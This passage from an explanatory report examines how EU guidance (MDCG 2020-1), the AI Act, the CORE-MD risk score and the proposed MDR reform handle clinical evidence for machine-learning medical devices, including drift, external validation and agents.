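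The two sides also disagree about clinical follow-up after launch. COCIR relies on follow-up studies to confirm the non-clinical results. Team-NB normally expects no specific follow-up studies for devices under Article 61(10), and regards plans for them as a sign that clinical data were appropriate from the start. On this view, COCIR's plans for hospital studies of the brain program would count against using the exception.

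Much of this dispute depends on whether a test on stored scans produces clinical data. Under the MDR, such data must come from the use of a device, and Team-NB adds that the use must be in the intended clinical context. Running a program on old scans in an office arguably doesn't count as such use. But MDCG 2020-1 accepts retrospective studies as evidence of clinical performance, so a notified body that follows it could accept the brain program's reader study under the ordinary rule, without the exception. COCIR's proposed evidence for this program is therefore more convincing than its proposed legal route.

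Notified bodies are unhappy with the rule as well. According to RAPS, Team-NB complained that Article 61(10) had created an "artificial divide" between devices with and without clinical data, when most rely on a mix. Team-NB said this led to long debates about whether the exception applied, which took attention away from finding the best evidence. COCIR had asked the MDCG for guidance on the rule in 2022. OpenRegulatory's list includes an MDCG document on exemptions from clinical investigations under Article 61(4) to (6), but none devoted to Article 61(10).

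### What outsiders can see

Certification files are confidential. The authorities that supervise notified bodies can inspect the full record of an assessment, but doctors, patients and researchers cannot. Manufacturers of class III and implantable devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, and the IVDR has a similar rule for class C and D tests. Most AI that reads scans is in class IIa or IIb, and its manufacturers have no such duty. A hospital that wants to know how a company tested its program has to ask the company or search the scientific literature.

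In *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) systematically searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked radiology AI products and found them for only 36. Most of the studies were about diagnostic accuracy. In a follow-up with data to 2023, Antonissen, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) counted 173 products, of which 66% had peer-reviewed evidence. The share of products with at least one study on something beyond accuracy, such as doctors' decisions, patient outcomes or costs, rose from 18% to 31%. Prospective studies remained rare, at 16% of the papers, down from 19%.

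The increase is encouraging, but about a third of products still had no published evidence, and more than two thirds had none beyond technical results and accuracy. This is roughly the expected result, because under MDCG 2020-1 accurate information counts as a benefit and retrospective data can prove it.

But the counts can't show whether the guidance caused this pattern, or whether notified bodies are too lenient. A company may have given its notified body a good study that it never published. A published paper may concern an older version of the program or a use that the certificate doesn't cover, or may have appeared after certification. Many of the early products also got their CE marks under the directives that preceded the MDR, which let manufacturers certify much medical software themselves. For those products, a lack of published studies is weak evidence of how notified bodies apply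 MDCG 2020-1. A better test would compare published evidence only for products with MDR certificates, and note which version of each program the researchers studied.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will add further requirements for most of these products. The MDCG (2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a group of member states' representatives on AI, explained how the Act fits with the device regulations in joint guidance (AIB 2025-1, also numbered MDCG 2025-6). A medical AI device is "high-risk" under the Act if the AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device also needs assessment by a notified body under the MDR or IVDR.

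In practice, this covers AI in MDR classes IIa, IIb and III and IVDR classes B, C and D, according to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It doesn't cover ordinary class I software or devices that hospitals make for their own use. High-risk status doesn't change a device's class under the MDR or IVDR, so a class IIa program stays in class IIa, but its manufacturer has to meet additional requirements.

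The joint guidance covers subjects from data governance to conformity assessment and monitoring after launch. Some of the Act's requirements overlap with the evidence under MDCG 2020-1. A manufacturer could use much of its technical performance testing to show the appropriate level of accuracy and robustness that the Act requires, for example. The Act also goes beyond this evidence. It requires both training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and it requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.

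The Act has no equivalent of clinical benefit, however. A program could have excellent training data, good documentation and a well-designed override button, and still not help patients. The manufacturer still has to establish the benefit through the clinical evaluation under the MDR or IVDR. The Act lets the manufacturer keep a single set of technical documentation for both laws, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device's conformity assessment.

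These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Commission then proposed a flexible timetable with 2 August 2028 as the latest date. *Updates on the Medical Device Regulation*, from the German law firm FGvW, pointed out that this would make planning difficult for companies. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the duties for high-risk devices to August 2028. It also requires the Commission to adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that limit the overlap between the AI Act and laws such as the MDR. If the Commission meets that deadline, manufacturers will have about a year between the adoption of those acts and the start of their own duties.

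## Does the guidance fit machine learning?

CORE-MD (Coordinating Research and Evidence for Medical Devices) doubts that MDCG 2020-1 is enough for medical AI. The EU funded this consortium of doctors, engineers, lawyers, regulators and other experts to advise regulators on clinical evidence for high-risk devices. In 2023, CORE-MD wrote that EU guidance did not yet describe the evidence that AI software needs. Two years later, Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues wrote more mildly, in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*, that the guidance "does not comprehensively describe" this evidence.

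Some of this is true of all medical devices. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, found that EU guidance doesn't tell manufacturers which study designs suit which type of device. Detailed technical rules called common specifications should have done so, but the EU has not developed them. EU rules also prohibit notified bodies from telling a manufacturer in advance which design they would accept, so a company, whether it makes software or hip implants, may learn that its study was inadequate only after paying for it. The guidance would therefore be a bad fit for AI if it missed problems that machine learning creates or makes much worse, but not merely because it is vague.

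### Training data and test data

A machine-learning model can memorise peculiarities of the examples it learns from, so it will look better than it is if developers test it on those same examples. MDCG 2020-1 does not require developers to keep training and test data separate. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared the MDR's requirements with 76 standards and guidance documents, and found no specific EU guidelines for validating AI on independent, external data.

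A notified body could still reject a test run on training data. The MDCG's questions about evidence include whether the test design suited its objective and whether the data set was appropriate, and for such a test the answer to both is no.

Suppose a company trains a model on 8,000 scans from one hospital and tests it on 2,000 different scans from the same hospital. If the hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, the model may have learned to recognise that scanner's images instead of the disease, and it would still score well on the test. Rademakers and colleagues warn that models are prone to picking up such spurious relationships, and that only tests on data from a range of real settings can rule them out. The MDCG's term "generalisability" covers this problem, but it is only an optional example, so a manufacturer could leave it out or test it at a single additional site. The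 AI Act's requirement for representative data should narrow this gap once it applies.

### Which errors matter most?

Many models produce a score for each patient, and the company chooses the threshold above which the software flags the patient. With a higher threshold, the hypothetical program that checks 10,000 scans for a disease with 2% prevalence would raise fewer false alarms but miss more patients who have the disease.

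| | Original threshold (sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%) | Stricter threshold (sensitivity 80%, specificity 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 490 | 196 |
| Share of results that are correct | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Total harm if one missed patient is as bad as 10 false alarms | 690 | 596 |
| Total harm if one missed patient is as bad as 50 false alarms | 1,490 | 2,196 |

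The stricter threshold gives more correct results, but it is better only if a missed patient is less than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems unlikely for an aggressive cancer. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) argue that manufacturers should include the relative harm of these errors in their performance measures. Most of the 30 recent papers they reviewed on medical machine learning used only standard accuracy measures. In their calculations, a tenfold change in the relative harm of the two errors raised the overall risk by up to 196%.

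The MDCG lists sensitivity and specificity without explaining how to weigh one against the other. But it requires manufacturers to weigh benefits against risks, so they have to address this trade-off somewhere. The problem is much older than machine learning, since any blood test with a cut-off value involves the same trade-off. More detailed advice would be useful, but the lack of it is a fairly weak argument that the guidance doesn't suit AI.

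### Links that nobody has described

Under MDCG 2020-1, the clinical association has to rest on accepted or published knowledge, but a machine learning model can find previously unknown links. If a model predicted kidney failure from photographs of the retina using a feature that nobody could identify, its manufacturer would find little literature to cite.

The manufacturer could fill this gap with clinical performance data, as in the MDCG's example of the sleep app and CPAP. But one study would then have to support two of the three components. If most patients with kidney failure came from a clinic with its own type of camera, the model might have learned to recognise the camera, and the study would appear to confirm both the link and the accuracy. A second study at other clinics would guard against this, but the MDCG doesn't ask for one.

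For more ordinary products, the association can be too easy to show. If a program outputs "aneurysm", that output is linked to aneurysms by definition, so a literature review adds little. The important question is how often the program is right.

### Opaque models and their users

Developers often can't explain in clinical terms why a model flagged a particular scan. MDCG 2020-1 doesn't discuss this, and Atmaca and colleagues point out that the MDR doesn't require AI models to be explainable.

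Such a requirement might not achieve much at present. Rademakers and colleagues consider current explanation methods often inadequate, and see no rigorous way yet to ensure that explanations help users recognise bad advice. An output that the user can check may be more valuable. Their example is a program that outlines a structure on a scan. A doctor can see whether the line is in the right place, even if nobody understands how the model drew it, but can't check an estimated 37% risk of a heart attack just by looking at it.

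A more serious omission is how clinicians and software perform together. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 92% of tumours and a program alone finds 90%. Together they might find more than 92% if they tend to miss different tumours, or fewer if the radiologist stops looking carefully where the program flags nothing. Testing the program's accuracy on its own doesn't show which will happen. Neither does a usability assessment, since software can be pleasant to use and still mislead people. Rademakers and colleagues add that inexperienced users, who might benefit most from these tools, may also be worse at overseeing them.

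The MDCG wants manufacturers to test software with every intended user group under realistic conditions, and such a test could compare doctors working with and without the program. COCIR's plan for its brain program includes this comparison. But the MDCG doesn't require it, even for software that benefits patients only through doctors' decisions. Atmaca and colleagues call for prospective and randomised trials that include clinicians, and for guidance on what clinicians should do when they disagree with the software.

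### Models that change or lose accuracy

A model can lose accuracy even if its manufacturer changes nothing. A hospital may buy new scanners or start to treat older patients, so that the scans the model receives no longer resemble its training data. Engineers call this drift. Validation at each new release wouldn't catch it, but the continuous monitoring that the MDCG also asks for could.

The guidance leaves manufacturers to decide what to measure, how often, and how large a drop in performance should lead them to act. In routine care, there is also often no known correct answer to check the software's output against. Usage data can show at once that a program has started to flag fewer scans, but the tumours it missed may be found only months later, when patients return with symptoms.

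A model that keeps learning while in use is harder to accommodate, because it has no distinct releases to validate. Atmaca and colleagues note that the MDR has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring such models, and that manufacturers may freeze their models as a result. The main obstacle is the law, which the MDCG can't change by rewriting its guidance.

There is also a good argument for guidance that doesn't mention any particular technology. Questions about intended purpose, patients and users apply to all software, and a chapter on neural networks written in March 2020 would probably look dated by now. But at the moment each notified body has to supply the detail itself, and Fraser and colleagues blame this arrangement for inconsistent and unpredictable decisions. The MDCG could keep its general text and add a short supplement on AI, which it could revise more often.

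### The CORE-MD risk score

Such a supplement could include a points system proposed by CORE-MD. Rademakers and colleagues built it from the three components of MDCG 2020-1 to help determine how much clinical evidence an AI product needs before launch, with more points indicating higher risk.

| Part of the score | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical association | 1: strong association, easy human oversight, full transparency | 2: moderate association, difficult oversight, incomplete transparency | 3: weak association, no possible oversight, no transparency |
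| Technical performance | 1: broad external validation | 2: narrow external validation | 3: internal validation only |
| Clinical performance: the patient's situation | 1: non-serious | 2: serious | 3: critical |
| Clinical performance: the software's function | 1: informs | 2: drives decisions | 3: diagnoses or treats |

The two clinical rows add up to between 2 and 6 points, and the total ranges from 4 to 12. Rademakers and colleagues recommend an extended evaluation before launch if the clinical score is at least 5, or if the clinical and technical scores together are at least 6. A tool that only informs doctors in a critical situation has 4 clinical points. Broad external validation brings its combined score to 5, which keeps it in the lower-risk group, but narrow validation brings it to 6, so it needs the extended evaluation. Of the 27 possible combinations of situation, function and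 validation, only 10 stay below both thresholds.

The technical part fills the gap on test data. "Internal validation" means the test data came from the same setting as the training data, such as the same institution, equipment and group of patients. Broad external validation requires separate data from other centres, equipment, times, observers and patient groups. Companies have a useful incentive to test more widely because doing so can lower their score.

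The association part is less convincing. It combines the strength of a scientific link with transparency and human oversight, but an opaque model can rely on a very well-established link. Rademakers and colleagues would give the outline-drawing program 1 point despite its opacity, because doctors can check its output. This is sensible, but it shows that the row mostly measures oversight, while the MDCG's component concerns the scientific link.

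CORE-MD consulted clinical experts in two rounds of voting in 2023, with 33 participants in the first and 26 in the second. Statements needed 70% support. A scoring system received 80%, and 88% agreed that low-risk AI with a clear benefit could enter the market with less evidence if formal follow-up was compulsory. These votes support having a score, but they don't show that its thresholds are right. Rademakers and colleagues acknowledge that the score's usefulness still needs to be evaluated. The score has no official status, although they presented it to two MDCG working groups. One author owns shares in a company that develops AI for heart scans, and another has share options in the digital health company Ada Health.

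The CORE-MD score gives a very different result from MDCG 2020-1 for one of the MDCG's own examples, a program that finds aneurysms on CT scans. Diagnosis counts for 3 points, and an abdominal aortic aneurysm is at least serious (2) and arguably critical (3). The total of 5 or 6 clinical points is enough to require an extended evaluation, however well the company has validated the program. The MDCG considered the literature, technical tests and a usability assessment sufficient. The CORE-MD result seems better for a condition that can kill within hours.

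The same program also detects liver cysts, which are usually harmless. That function alone would score 4 clinical points and, with broad validation, would stay in the lower-risk group. Rademakers and colleagues advise scoring a product by its most critical possible use, so this program would be scored on its detection of aneurysms. But a company could reduce the clinical score to 3 or 4 points without changing the software, by rewriting its claim to say that the program only "informs" radiologists. Notified bodies would have to watch for this.

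### What would the proposed reform change?

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to both device regulations in COM(2025) 1023. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) assessed how the amendments would affect AI and found them well targeted overall but incomplete. One member of the group works for the device manufacturer Philips and another for a law firm. A third, Stephen Gilbert, also co-wrote the paper on the CORE-MD score.

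The proposal would widen the definition of clinical data to include studies in the scientific literature that have not been peer-reviewed. It is unclear whether preprints would count, which matters for machine learning because researchers often post their results long before a journal accepts them. The proposal would also make it easier to rely on non-clinical evidence alone and encourages methods such as computer simulation. COCIR's tests on a digital phantom would probably benefit. Freyer and colleagues welcome the wider choice of evidence but question whether it would protect patients well enough, particularly with higher-risk AI. The change would not provide evidence of how doctors perform with the software. The MDCG would have to update MDCG 2020-1 because it reproduces the current definition of clinical data.

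The Commission also wants to allow predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which would let manufacturers make pre-approved updates. For example, the maker of the CT program might plan to retrain it for new scanners and specify the sensitivity that each new version must reach on a fixed set of test scans. Such a plan would fit well with the MDCG's advice to consider validation at each release. However, a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees, and Freyer and colleagues report that in the United States the flexibility of these plans depends on what the regulator will accept.

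The new Rule 11 would put software in class I by default, and in a higher class if it informs or drives clinical decisions in more serious situations. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to stay in class I, because even informing decisions in a serious situation would lead to class IIa. They also worry that the line between "informing" and "driving" is vague, since it would now help determine whether a product needs a notified body.

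Two smaller changes could affect how companies develop evidence. Makers of highly innovative devices could get faster reviews and scientific advice from an expert panel, which would partly make up for notified bodies being unable to advise on study designs. Regulators could also set up sandboxes, in which companies test new products and new kinds of evidence under supervision for a limited time. Freyer and colleagues consider sandboxes suitable for testing adaptive algorithms, but not for approving them on a large scale.

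The European Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the proposal, which Freyer and colleagues expect them to do in 2027 or 2028. Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies. TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies, which would lose work if fewer products needed their approval. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* also covered the committee's position.

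### Language models and agents

Neither CORE-MD's score nor the Commission's proposal covers the newest kinds of medical AI. Rademakers and colleagues excluded large language models from their paper. According to Freyer and colleagues, the proposal doesn't address open-ended learning or agents, which are AI systems that use other tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

MDCG 2020-1 works for a language model with a narrow task. For example, if the model reads radiology reports and flags patients who are overdue for another scan, doctors can label a set of old reports with the right answers, and the manufacturer can measure sensitivity and specificity as usual.

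An assistant that answers any clinical question is much harder to evaluate. The MDCG wants evidence for each indication and each claimed benefit, but such an assistant has no natural list of indications. It may also give a different answer when a doctor rephrases the question, so even a large test would cover only a small part of how people use it. The manufacturer could limit the intended purpose to a few conditions, but doctors would probably still ask about others unless it also stopped the software from answering those questions.

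Agents raise the problem of change again. Freyer and colleagues mention systems that search databases such as PubMed, a large index of medical research. A new paper could change such a system's advice overnight, without a new release to prompt the manufacturer to validate it again. An agent might also control several medical devices. Evaluating each combination separately, as the MDCG requires, is manageable for a fixed product, but an agent that can freely combine eight devices has 255 possible combinations. Testing each device separately wouldn't show how they work together. The manufacturer would have to restrict the agent to tested combinations, giving up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.
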